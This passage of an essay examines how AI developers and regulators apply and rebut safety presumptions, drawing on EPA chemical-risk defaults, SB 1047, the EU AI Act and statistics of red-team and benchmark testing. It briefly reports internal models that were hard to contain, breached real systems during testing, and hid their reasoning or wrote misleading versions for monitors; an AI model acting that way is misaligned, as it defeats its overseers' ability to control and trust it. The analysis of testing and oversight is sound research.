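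The break-in had already happened, so OpenAI didn't need to presume anything to respond to it. OpenAI's own statements did not clearly separate the two causes. It described both sets of measures in one post on 18 August, and Fortune (2026) reported that it told journalists the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that it had paused training after the incident to harden its training systems. Fortune called this the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. It also wrote that the company had determined Astra to be a Critical risk, a conclusion OpenAI did not reach until September.

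### Ruling a threshold out

In October 2025, Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 under ASL-2, its lighter set of protections, although its two most recent models had both needed ASL-3. Haiku was a smaller model, so Anthropic ran a limited set of automated tests in biology and autonomy, which was enough to rule out the need for ASL-3. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), Haiku 4.5 performed about as well as Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model with ASL-2 protections, and stayed well below the ASL-3 thresholds.

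This was an easy case because Haiku 4.5 wasn't among the most capable models, and people could already use a similar model, Sonnet 4, with the same light protections. A mistake would therefore have added little risk. But if Anthropic had underestimated Sonnet 4, it would probably have underestimated Haiku 4.5 too, which weakens the comparison.

Anthropic still reasons this way. In autumn 2026, it judged that Claude Sonnet 5.5 was below its higher thresholds because it was no more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, which had not reached them (Anthropic, 2026). Sonnet 5.5 therefore got lighter biological safeguards than Opus 5.5, whose safeguards also restrict some biology research that could do good as well as harm. Anthropic had added these restrictions even though it found Opus 5.5 below the higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

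OpenAI also concluded that Astra wasn't Critical in biology, because the model fell short of the thresholds on all four of the company's current tests for that level. Those tests involve tasks such as predicting how mutations change a protein. In the same release, OpenAI demonstrated that Astra had a Critical capability in cybersecurity and presumed that it had a High one in biology.

### What the safeguards cost

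The critics are right that safeguards interfere with legitimate work. SecureBio found that Astra with its biological safeguards allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, compared with 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio wanted it to refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Defenders of computer systems lost more, because they often write a trial exploit to check whether a flaw is real and how urgently it needs fixing. Under its ordinary safeguards, Astra completed only 2.4% of such tasks. It completed 92% for users in Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders, but at first only a small group of testers had access to the advanced capabilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would stop some legitimate security work. OpenAI also warned that its monitors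 might interrupt long tasks unrelated to security.

OpenAI had demonstrated Astra's cyber capability by then, so Astra would have needed safeguards even without a presumption. Even so, the Critical finding made only a small difference to defenders. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had assessed as High, completed just 5% of the same tasks under its ordinary safeguards. In biology, safeguards still restrict users because of a danger that nobody has confirmed.

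The critics also have a point about how long a presumption can last. OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025, and 14 months later it was still relying on precaution when it treated Astra as High. Astra exceeded the thresholds on three of the four relevant tests, but OpenAI suspected that two of those three had become too easy to be informative. One of them had 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, and Astra answered 63% correctly. OpenAI counts refusals as correct to avoid underestimating a model, which raised the score to 90%, above the 80% threshold.

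This creates a loop in which training a model to refuse more often makes it appear more capable on the adjusted test, which strengthens the case for training it to refuse. Astra's classification did not depend on this loop, because the model exceeded two other thresholds without any adjustment. OpenAI could also avoid the loop by testing a version that doesn't refuse, as it did in several of its tests for Critical biology. OpenAI wrote that further studies of how much its models help people in real laboratories might change the High classification.

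Classifications have risen largely because the models have improved. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's best models were classified as below High in November 2025, presumed High in February 2026, and demonstrated Critical in September. Rapid progress also gives developers little reason to re-examine an old presumption, because by the time a laboratory study of one model is finished, its successor is on sale and may need the same safeguards anyway. A presumption that could be rebutted can therefore last for years. Anthropic had left itself free to loosen the protections on Opus 4, but it was still using ASL-3 protections for Opus 5.5 in September 2026.

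### Models that stayed inside

Some powerful models remained unreleased in 2026. One was Anthropic's "Model 2", covered in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains and evaluates without intending to release. Employees were using it heavily for coding and generating data.

Anthropic admitted that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in its models. A strict presumption would apply here. Anthropic nevertheless judged the risk of the most serious harms to be low and kept using the model. It had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*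 (2026) reports that Anthropic's own models had also breached real systems during testing. By Anthropic's account, it kept Model 2 internal because it had never planned to sell it, not because of a presumption or a demonstrated danger.

A report of 24 November is much more about demonstrated danger. In *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen sources and reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. The sources said that the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. The employees' fears come from what the models did rather than from untested capabilities.

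The anonymous sources described an argument inside the companies, but no decision yet to withhold a particular model permanently. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and added that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A rule that only forbids release would still let a company's own staff use a dangerous model.

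### When no safeguard is good enough

The critics' argument applies to a presumption that forbids release until the developer rebuts it. Most presumptions that companies adopted in 2025 and 2026 instead required safeguards, so the developer could release the model once these were ready, without first determining whether it had the dangerous capabilities.

A rule against release needs more evidence than a rule requiring safeguards. In the earlier example, with $1 billion at stake, safeguards were worthwhile if the probability of the capability was above 1%. If no safeguard works, and the only protection is to withhold a model worth $200 million to its developer and users, withholding it is worthwhile only if the probability is above 20%. At a probability of 5%, the developer should therefore install safeguards if effective ones exist, and release the model without them if they don't. The companies'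 wording, "we cannot rule it out", may be a sensible reason to add a filter, but a regulator that copied it into a rule against release would be using a standard suited to a much cheaper precaution.

OpenAI's framework came closest to a prohibition because it committed the company to halting development at the Critical level. When Astra approached that level, OpenAI paused only the work that didn't meet its new security standard. It is debatable whether this was the halt it had promised. Anthropic had once committed to pausing the training of models whose capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. Axios reported that Anthropic weakened this commitment in February 2026, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections.

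The companies also decided for themselves when their safeguards were good enough. Their record shows that a presumption need not stop a release when the developer applying it wants to sell the model. An official who would be blamed for a disaster and gains nothing from a successful product might apply the same presumption much more strictly.

The two kinds of rule have the same effect when a developer publishes a model's weights. Astra's monitors, filters, account bans and vetted access all depend on OpenAI running the model on its own servers. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without these safeguards and train away its refusals. A rule that requires adequate safeguards then forbids release until the developer shows that the model lacks the capability. OpenAI set out to show this for its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025.

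Keeping a model on the company's servers may not be enough either. In September 2026, OpenAI was still working out what safeguards a model with Critical biological capability would need, and had brought together 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders for two days to help. If OpenAI can't rule out that capability in a future model and those safeguards don't yet exist, its own framework will require it to withhold the model.

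## How have other regulators and AI laws allowed protective presumptions to be overturned?

Chemical regulators have had a similar problem for decades. Suppose a fifth of the rats that breathe a high concentration of a solvent get cancer. A regulator needs to know whether someone near a factory who breathes a thousandth as much has a one-in-a-million chance of cancer. No experiment can answer this directly, because animal studies can detect only cancer rates between about 1% and 50%, according to the National Academies' *Strategies for Improving Risk Assessment*, part of a 1994 review of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The regulator has to assume how the risk changes between the high dose and the low one, and the solvent's manufacturer will want a chance to show that the assumption is wrong.

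### Defaults for chemicals

The standard account of these assumptions is the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known as the Red Book. Congress requested it after agencies' decisions on many substances, including saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde insulation, came under attack. The committee concluded that the basic problem was incomplete data, which no reorganisation of the agencies could fix. It recommended that agencies write down in advance how they would fill each common gap in the data. It defined a default as the option that, as a matter of policy, seems "the best choice in the absence of data to the contrary".

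EPA published such guidelines for cancer in 1986. Three of its defaults matter most here:

- If a substance causes cancer in animals, it can cause cancer in people.
- People are at least as sensitive as the most sensitive animal species tested.
- At low doses, risk is proportional to dose. A thousandth of the dose carries a thousandth of the risk, and no dose is completely safe.

EPA chose the last of these, the proportional model, because it had reasonable scientific support and was more cautious than most plausible alternatives. EPA did not claim to know that the model was true. A company that thought its chemical was harmless below some dose bore the burden of persuasion and had to produce "adequate evidence" of that.

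EPA used these defaults widely. By 1994, it had estimated the cancer risk from breathing 38 of the 189 air pollutants Congress had listed as hazardous, and it used the proportional model for all 38.

### How much evidence is adequate?

The 1986 guidelines did not define "adequate evidence". The 1994 committee found that EPA seemed to drop a default when knowledgeable scientists agreed that it should, but had never set out its criteria for doing so. The committee thought this risked letting officials drop a default whenever it became politically inconvenient. It also worried that very rigid criteria would turn the defaults into fixed rules.

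The committee then tried and failed to agree on a standard. One member, Adam Finkel, argued for keeping defaults that are both scientifically plausible and protective in *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, an appendix to the National Academies report. Two others, Roger McClellan and Warner North, objected in another appendix. On their reading, Finkel would replace a default only if it stopped being plausible, or if a plausible alternative gave a higher estimate of the risk. They wanted estimates to reflect current science, with any judgement about caution made beforehand in the guidelines.

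Suppose the default implies that a factory will cause ten cancers, while new research suggests it will cause none, and toxicologists think there is an 80% chance that the research is right. McClellan and North would probably accept the new estimate, but Finkel would probably keep the old one because a theory with a 20% chance of being true is still plausible. Neither side would report the expected number of cancers, which is two. An official needs that number to weigh the cost of a filter against the harm it prevents, but the committee doubted that anyone could put reliable probabilities on competing theories.

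The committee declined to recommend either standard because it considered the choice a matter of policy rather than science. It agreed that EPA should be more precise about the kind and strength of evidence it required. It also wanted officials to hear about plausible alternatives that had not met the standard.

### Kidney tumours in male rats

In 1991, EPA listed unusually precise conditions for overturning a default presumption. Unleaded gasoline and several chemicals, including d-limonene (found in citrus peel) and some ingredients of industrial solvents, gave male rats kidney cancer. Under its defaults, EPA would have presumed that these substances could cause cancer in people.

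However, female rats and other species did not get the tumours. Because some of these products were economically important, researchers studied the cause at length. They found that the chemicals bind to alpha-2u-globulin, a protein that male rats' livers make in large amounts. The bound protein builds up as droplets in the kidney and kills cells there. Other cells divide to replace them, and tumours eventually follow. Human kidneys contain no detectable amount of this protein.

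EPA's policy required evidence of three things before it would attribute a chemical's tumours to this process:

- Treated male rats have more and larger droplets in their kidney cells.
- The protein in the droplets is alpha-2u-globulin.
- The kidneys show the other damage that the theory predicts, such as cell death followed by regrowth.

EPA would ignore kidney tumours in male rats only if the chemical met every criterion and the tumours came solely from this process. The default still applied to any liver tumours the chemical caused, and to kidney tumours it caused in some other way. Outside scientists reviewed the policy at a public meeting, and EPA's Science Advisory Board endorsed it.

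To rebut the presumption about gasoline, a company only had to show that one piece of evidence against its product had a cause that people do not share. It did not have to prove that gasoline was harmless to people, which would have been impossible. The company could do this because the presumption rested on a particular finding, as some presumptions about AI models also do. For example, OpenAI could have explained away one of GPT-6 Astra's high biology scores by testing a version that doesn't refuse. If a presumption rested only on the possibility that a dangerous prompt exists, a developer would have no finding to explain away.

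Meeting the criteria shows that the tumours fit the theory, but the theory itself may be wrong. The 1994 committee noted an alternative that the toxicologist Ronald Melnick suggested in 1992, that the protein might only carry toxic chemicals to the kidney, where the chemicals do the damage. Other proteins might do the same in people, in which case the rat tumours would be relevant to people and every chemical that passed the test would have been wrongly cleared. EPA's critics and supporters could at least see which assumption they were arguing about.

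EPA's advisers did not accept every such theory. Trichloroethylene, a solvent for degreasing metal, caused liver tumours in a strain of mice that is especially prone to them. Its defenders argued that the tumours came from a process to which human livers might be much less sensitive. In 1987, the Science Advisory Board called this "plausible but unproven" and declined to endorse an exception, though it encouraged more research. In 2011, EPA classified trichloroethylene as a human carcinogen, mainly because of kidney cancers in people rather than the disputed liver tumours in mice. An exception in 1987 would have weakened a presumption that turned out to be right.

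### Changing the estimate

Evidence can also weaken a presumption without removing it, much as better elicitation can justify a smaller safety margin. Methylene chloride, another solvent, gave mice cancer. The body breaks it down in two ways, and research suggested that only one of them, which is less active in human tissue than in mouse tissue, produced the tumours. EPA therefore cut its estimate of the lifetime cancer risk from breathing one microgram per cubic metre, from 4.1 to 0.47 in a million.

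The new estimate depended on a model of human metabolism with many uncertain inputs. At least one analysis of those uncertainties by other researchers suggested that a cautious regulator should have raised the estimate instead of lowering it. The National Academies warned that EPA had to consider the uncertainty in the new model as well as the evidence against the old one. A developer that replaces a crude safety margin with a detailed calculation of what attackers can do runs the same risk, because the calculation may be more realistic than the margin but less cautious than it looks.

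Experiments on rats contradicted the default assumption that formaldehyde's cancer risk is proportional to its concentration. Many rats got nasal cancer at 14.3 parts per million. If risk were proportional to concentration, experimenters should have seen about 37 tumours at 5.6 parts per million and 15 at 2 parts per million. They saw two at the higher dose and none at the lower. When 15 tumours are expected, the probability of seeing none by chance is roughly *e*<sup>−15</sup>, or about 3 in 10 million, so the proportional model was wrong for these rats over this range of doses. An ordinary experiment could test the default because it predicted enough tumours for their near-absence to be informative. EPA still needed further studies on monkeys, whose breathing is closer to ours, to estimate what the result meant for people.

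### A regulator that kept waiting

Chlorine kills microbes in drinking water, but it produces small amounts of chloroform, which causes cancer in animals at high doses. The Safe Drinking Water Act requires EPA to set a health goal for each contaminant at a level with no known or anticipated harm, plus a margin of safety. If no dose is completely safe, the goal has to be zero. By 1998, EPA had concluded that the best science showed chloroform was harmful only above a certain dose. It still set the goal at zero that December because it wanted to wait for another report from its Science Advisory Board.

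Two chemical industry groups challenged the goal in *Chlorine Chemistry Council v. EPA*. In March 2000, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck it down because the Act requires EPA to use the best available science. In *City of Waukesha v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2003), the same court summarised its reasoning, saying that an agency could otherwise always justify delay by claiming it wanted to wait for more evidence. In striking down the goal, the court rejected the behaviour critics fear, in which a nervous official answers every result with a request for another test.

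The ruling had little practical effect. Two months later, the EPA's *Removal of the Maximum Contaminant Level Goal for Chloroform* (2000) deleted the goal but left the rest of the rules in place. In 2006, the EPA set a new goal of 0.07 milligrams per litre.

The court held EPA to a conclusion that the agency had already reached and conceded in court, rather than deciding for itself whether chloroform had a safe dose. In *Waukesha*, the city and several industry groups cited the chloroform ruling to challenge EPA's limits on radium and uranium in drinking water, and lost. A federal review had found no evidence linking uranium that people swallow to cancer. EPA presumed a risk anyway, because uranium gives off the same kind of radiation as other substances known to cause cancer, and the effect of the small doses in water would be very hard to detect. The D.C. Circuit deferred to EPA because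 the agency still believed that the evidence favoured its model.

The chloroform ruling helps a company only when the regulator admits that the evidence has changed, so a regulator that never reaches a conclusion is much safer from challenge. For AI, this is a reason to require whoever applies a presumption to publish what they currently believe and why. The presumptions that Anthropic and OpenAI adopted in 2025 were voluntary, so no court could have required the companies to act on their own evidence in this way.

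### Radiation

EPA's default for radiation, the linear no-threshold model, treats every dose as harmful in proportion to its size, and studies of low doses are too weak to test it. Suppose 40% of people get cancer anyway, and a low dose raises this to 40.1%. Among 100,000 exposed people, the radiation would cause about 100 extra cancers, but the total typically varies by about 155 through chance alone, so researchers would probably miss them. At a tenth of the dose, they would need 100 times as many people to have the same chance of noticing. Such studies will therefore probably find no extra cancers whether or not a safe dose exists. EPA said that among women who had swallowed radium while painting watch dials, too few had received low doses, "giving the illusion of a threshold". US policy is now changing, although no test has refuted the model. In July 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's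 *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework* proposed to drop the rule that licensees keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", even below the legal limits. An executive order had required the commission to reconsider both the rule and the model. The commission estimated that its changes would save the industry about $9.5 million a year. It would not change the main dose limits and, as the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026) explains, would keep the model but apply it more narrowly. The Energy Department had already dropped the rule, and the American Institute of Physics reported that the commission's final version was due in November.

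### Should a default be hard to overturn?

Wilson (1998), in *Default and Inference Options*, a working paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, argued that how firmly a default should hold depends on the kind of decision. Some agencies leave many similar decisions to expert staff. Senior officials can't check each one, so they need firm defaults to keep the staff's decisions in line with the policy that legislators chose. Such defaults will often be deliberately biased towards safety, and should require strong evidence to displace. For other decisions, Wilson thought an assumption should serve as a starting estimate. Evidence about the particular case should then shift it by an amount that depends on how reliable the evidence is.

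A hard default is probably also useful for the release of leading AI models, even though such releases don't look like the routine decisions that make up Wilson's first kind. There are only a few a year, each model is different, and senior people decide, which seems to favour assumptions that bend easily. But Wilson wanted hard defaults partly because staff may unwittingly decide differently from the senior officials they act for, and a company about to sell its best model has a stronger reason to stray from a safety policy, since it profits from the release.

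Industry critics thought EPA's defaults were already too hard to overturn, and that its worst-case assumptions exaggerated risks. Regulation's *The Peril of Risk Assessment* (1991) quotes William Ruckelshaus, a former head of EPA, who said that risk assessment must rest on "scientific evidence and scientific consensus only". An estimate that combines three assumptions, each of which overstates the risk tenfold, is a thousand times too high. A developer could exaggerate risk in the same way by assuming the most skilled attacker, the largest future improvement in elicitation and the least effective safeguards. But agencies can't always meet Ruckelshaus's standard. The National Academies pointed out that where the science doesn't settle which model is right, choosing any default, or choosing to have none, is a policy decision.

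Rebuttal can also be too easy for companies that can pay for it. In every example the 1994 committee gave of EPA giving up a default, the risk estimate went down. The committee noted that new evidence could just as well push an estimate up. But companies have a strong reason to pay for research that might clear their products, and few people make money by showing that a chemical is worse than EPA assumes. If a study has a 10% chance of wrongly making a chemical look safe, a company that commissions ten independent studies has a 65% chance of getting at least one such result, and it can submit only that one. An AI developer that runs many tests and reports only some of them has the same advantage, so any rule that allows rebuttal should require the developer to submit all of its results.

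Defaults can last a long time when nobody presses the regulator to revisit them. The committee found that EPA had seldom reopened a cancer assessment on its own initiative because of new science, and named the agency's dioxin review as one of the few exceptions. EPA had not revised its cadmium assessment since 1985, although it agreed with its advisers that different cadmium compounds probably carry different risks. Whether a rule is too hard or too easy to rebut can depend on whether the chemical has a rich defender, such as an oil company that sells it.

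### California's exemption

SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in February 2024, was the first AI bill to include a presumption of this kind. The bill's exemption required developers to "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability. Opponents objected that no developer could do this, especially before it had a model to test.

The bill had partial answers to both objections. A developer that could not claim the exemption before training could test the finished model and claim it then. A developer could also claim the exemption without searching for hazardous capabilities, if its model would score lower than an older model on all the relevant benchmarks and would be no more capable in general. The older model had to be either already exempt or a smaller one that plainly lacked such capabilities. Anthropic later used similar reasoning to release Claude Haiku 4.5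 with lighter protections.

Comparing a new model with an older one is a finite test that takes little effort. But it can't clear a model more capable than all earlier ones, the kind people worry about most, and any mistake about the older model carries over to the new one. For a new leading model, the developer still had to decide what it could "reasonably exclude", and the bill left much of that to guidance that officials had yet to write. A developer that made an honest mistake could avoid a violation if it reported the mistake within 30 days of finishing training and shut the model down until it complied with the rest of the bill.

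Lawmakers dropped the exemption that summer. In August, they also replaced a requirement to provide "reasonable assurance" against severe harm with a duty to take "reasonable care". These changes left no presumption to rebut. They addressed the objection that the bill demanded the impossible, but the bill no longer required anyone to reach a conclusion about the model.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. His main complaint was that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, when he thought smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A later California bill, SB 53, became law in 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, but it doesn't presume that any model is dangerous.

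### Europe's training threshold

The European Union's AI Act contains a rebuttable presumption. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Such a model counts as having "systemic risk", and its provider must test it, reduce any risks found, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The provider can still sell the model while the presumption stands.

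Training compute is easy to measure, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. But it is a rough guide to capability, because a developer can waste compute on a bad training run or find a method that needs much less. The European Commission can therefore change the compute threshold or designate a model that falls below it.

Article 52 sets out how a provider can rebut the presumption. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. With the notification, it may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model keeps its classification. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission said that the evidence could include measured or forecast benchmark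 results.

Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and the training goes badly. If the model scores far below the leading models on a wide range of tests, the company has a good case for rebutting the presumption. The law defines systemic risk by reference to the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the company doesn't need to show that no prompt could ever draw out a dangerous capability. This makes the presumption much easier to rebut than one based on "we cannot rule it out".

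Comparing a model with the most advanced ones also has a weakness. As the most advanced models improve, a model whose abilities stay the same becomes easier to clear, although it is no less able to help somebody build a weapon. A model well behind the leading models of 2026 may be more dangerous than any that existed when the Act was passed. The Commission could prevent this by considering what a model can do as well as where it ranks, and the word "exceptionally" gives it room to be strict. The Act does not specify tests or scores, so providers have to learn what "sufficiently substantiated" means from the Commission's decisions.

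The law is more exact about repeat attempts to overturn a designation. If the Commission has designated a model on its own initiative, the provider can request a reassessment after six months, and again six months after each refusal, but each request must give objective, detailed and new reasons. EPA's chemical defaults had no such timetable for repeat challenges.

### A burden on the government

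In October 2026, Politico published a draft US bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would instead put the burden of proof on the government, which could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

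Suppose a month of testing finds no dangerous capability in a new model, but the testers admit that a better team might have found one. Under the first version of SB 1047, the developer would probably have had to adopt safeguards. Under the EU's law, a model above the training threshold would keep its classification unless the provider convinced the Commission otherwise. Under the Anthropic draft, the government would have no grounds to go to court and could not stop the release.

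The draft avoids the critics' objection because nobody has to prove that a capability is absent. The government has to prove that one is present, which is logically easier but would not be enough to win. Even if the government showed that a model can guide a novice through making a virus, a court might find the risk catastrophic but not imminent, because the government hadn't shown that anyone was about to try it. By the time it could point to a particular plot, the model might have been on sale for months. If the developer had published the weights, a court order would come too late to get them back.

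The government would also depend on evidence the developer holds, including the version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. A rule that makes the government prove danger therefore works only if government testers have full access to the model and enough time before release to find the evidence they would need to show a judge.

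## How much does a test that finds nothing prove?

Whoever bears the burden of proof, somebody eventually has to decide how much to trust a test in which nothing dangerous appeared. For a test made up of many separate attempts, the answer starts from a short calculation. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer in a share *p* of attempts. (Here *p* is a rate, not the probability that the model has a capability.) Each attempt then has a 1 − *p* chance of being harmless, and if the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* of them are harmless is

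(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If a model behaves harmfully in 1% of attempts, a developer that tests it 100 times has a 37% chance of seeing no harm and wrongly clearing it. The 299 attempts in Kaur's calculation reduce that chance to below 5%. To stay below 5% when the rate is ten times lower, at 0.1%, the developer needs about ten times as many attempts (2,995).

### The rule of three

Testers usually have the opposite problem. They have seen no harm in *n* attempts and want to know how high the true rate could be. The usual method is to find the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance of happening, by solving (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small,

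*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a model that answers all of them harmlessly has a rate of harmful answers below about 0.57%, or 1 in 174, with 95% confidence. The 95% means that a model with a higher rate would have passed less than 5% of the time, not that there is a 95% chance that this model's rate is below 0.57%.

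A rate of 0.57% may still be far too high. If a service received a million such requests a day, it could give about 5,700 harmful answers daily.

Drug companies use the same rule for side effects not seen in their trials. If 3,000 patients took a drug and none had liver failure, the upper limit on the rate of liver failure is 1 in 1,000. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. The limit depends only on the size of the trial, so it would be the same for a drug that never harms the liver. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied. The absence of reported liver failure in 3,000 patients proves very little if nobody measured their liver function.

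### How much should a clean result change your mind?

The rule of three ignores what people believed before the test and what a mistake would cost. Kaur includes both. Suppose a model's harm rate is either unacceptable, *p*<sub>1</sub>, or acceptable, *p*<sub>0</sub>. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is its probability if the rate is unacceptable, divided by its probability if the rate is acceptable:

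Λ = [(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)]<sup>*n*</sup>.

After the test, the odds that the model is unacceptable equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio Λ. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence of safety.

Kaur usually assumes that an acceptable model is half as harmful as an unacceptable one. If the unacceptable rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, a clean run on 520 prompts gives a likelihood ratio of 0.07, so someone who started with even odds should now think there is about a 7% chance that the model is unacceptable. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and the same person should still think the chance is 44%.

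How small the ratio has to be depends on the stakes. Write *O* for the odds, before the test, that the model is unacceptable, and *K* for how many times worse a wrong release is than a needless delay. Releasing the model is worthwhile if the odds after the test, *O* × Λ, are no higher than 1/*K*. The test therefore has to achieve

Λ ≤ 1 / (*K* × *O*).

With even odds and a wrong release 100 times worse than a delay, the ratio must be 1/100 or less. If the developer already thinks there is only a 20% chance that the model is unacceptable, the odds are 1 to 4 and a ratio of 1/25 is enough. Kaur's formula gives the number of clean, independent attempts that each standard requires:

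| Standard | Unacceptable rate of 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of false clearance below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Λ of 1/10 or less | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Λ of 1/100 or less | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Most of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined are large enough for the 299 attempts, but even the largest, with 2,100 prompts, is far too small to test for rare harms.

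Kaur turns this into two theorems about a developer that can afford at most *N* attempts. If an acceptable model is half as harmful as an unacceptable one, the lowest unacceptable rate that a clean result can usefully test is about

*p*<sub>min</sub> ≈ −2 ln(Λ) / *N*,

where Λ is the ratio the developer needs. Above this rate, some affordable number of clean attempts is enough. Below it, no affordable number is. With a budget of 100,000 attempts, the limit is about 1 in 72,000 if the developer only wants to halve the odds, and about 1 in 11,000 if it needs a ratio of 1/100. For rarer harms, Kaur thinks the field should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. Kaur doesn't claim that help with biological weapons is that rare, because nobody has measured the rate well.

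Kaur works at the research arm of APIsec, a security company, and such companies may benefit if developers buy more skilled testing. The algebra is correct, though, and anyone can check it. The conclusions need more care because the table's figures for Λ assume that an acceptable model gives harmful answers half as often as an unacceptable one. If an acceptable model never gives them, the number of attempts needed falls from 915 to 459.

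Kaur also writes that when harm is common enough, a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. If an unacceptable model answers harmfully 1% of the time, it would give about five harmful answers to 520 prompts, while an acceptable model would give two or three. A single harmful answer is therefore also evidence of safety, though weaker evidence than no harmful answers, as Kaur later acknowledges.

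Kaur's claim that more prompts don't help when success is rare is also too strong. Suppose a model has a dangerous capability but reveals it in only 1 of every 10,000 attempts. Testers learn little from 1,000 attempts that find nothing, because this model would produce that result about 90% of the time. It would get through 100,000 attempts without revealing the capability less than 0.01% of the time. More attempts are useless only if the test's prompts could never elicit the capability.

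Testers can also learn more from each attempt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered models to give harmful answers more readily, sampled from the altered versions, and corrected for how much less likely the originals were to give the same answers. With 500 samples, they could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, showing that the original model's rate was below that would take 30,000 samples with no harmful answers. Kaur's limit assumes ordinary sampling, so it doesn't apply to this method. But testers need access to the model's internals, and they may miss harmful answers that the altered version rarely gives.

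Developers can also forecast how a model will behave on more prompts than they have tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each test prompt was to produce a harmful answer. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as the number of prompts grew, which let them forecast harms across up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. A developer relying on such a forecast has to assume that the trend continues.

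### A sharper test beats a longer one

Benchmarks are an inefficient way to find rare harms because even a dangerous model passes almost every question. Suppose instead that a team of experts spends several weeks trying to get a model to complete a dangerous task. The team succeeds 90% of the time when the model can do the task and appears to succeed 10% of the time when it can't, perhaps because graders mistake a convincing but flawed protocol for a working one.

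If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. Kaur measures evidence in bits, each of which halves or doubles the odds, and this failure provides 3.17 bits. A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence about a harm rate of 0.1%. If the odds start even and a wrong release is 100 times worse than a delay, the required ratio is 1/100. Two failed campaigns give 1/81, which falls just short, and three give 1/729, which is easily enough.

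These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, and nobody has measured them for a real red team. The gap between the two success rates matters more than either rate alone. If the team succeeds against 90% of capable models but also appears to succeed against 85% of incapable ones, each failure gives a ratio of only 2/3, and the developer needs 12 failures instead of three. Red teams often report their attack success rate, but readers can't tell from that rate alone which of these teams is testing the model.

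### What counts as one attempt?

An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last answer, has made only one independent attempt. If she starts from a wrong idea about how to get past the model's refusals, all hundred prompts may fail for the same reason. For a second independent attempt, the developer has to start again with another expert who hasn't seen her work. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to exaggerate a result by counting linked prompts as separate attempts.

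Benchmarks have a milder version of this problem, because their writers often produce many prompts from one template. If each template has 25 prompts, and answers to prompts from the same template have a correlation of 0.1, then 520 prompts carry roughly as much information as 153 independent ones.

In the 2023 model card for Claude 2, for example, Anthropic reported testing 328 prompts and judging the model's response to four of them more harmful than a standard refusal. But it sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't say how many were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate how many prompts lead to harmful responses, but not how often a user would get one. Kaur looked at nine such disclosures from AI developers and found only one harm rate with both an exact count of harmful results and an exact total.

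### Positive controls

A figure like the 90% in Kaur's example has to come from running the campaign on a positive control. Drug regulators ask for a similar check. FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) uses the term "assay sensitivity" for a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. Without it, a new drug may appear as good as an old one only because neither worked in that trial.

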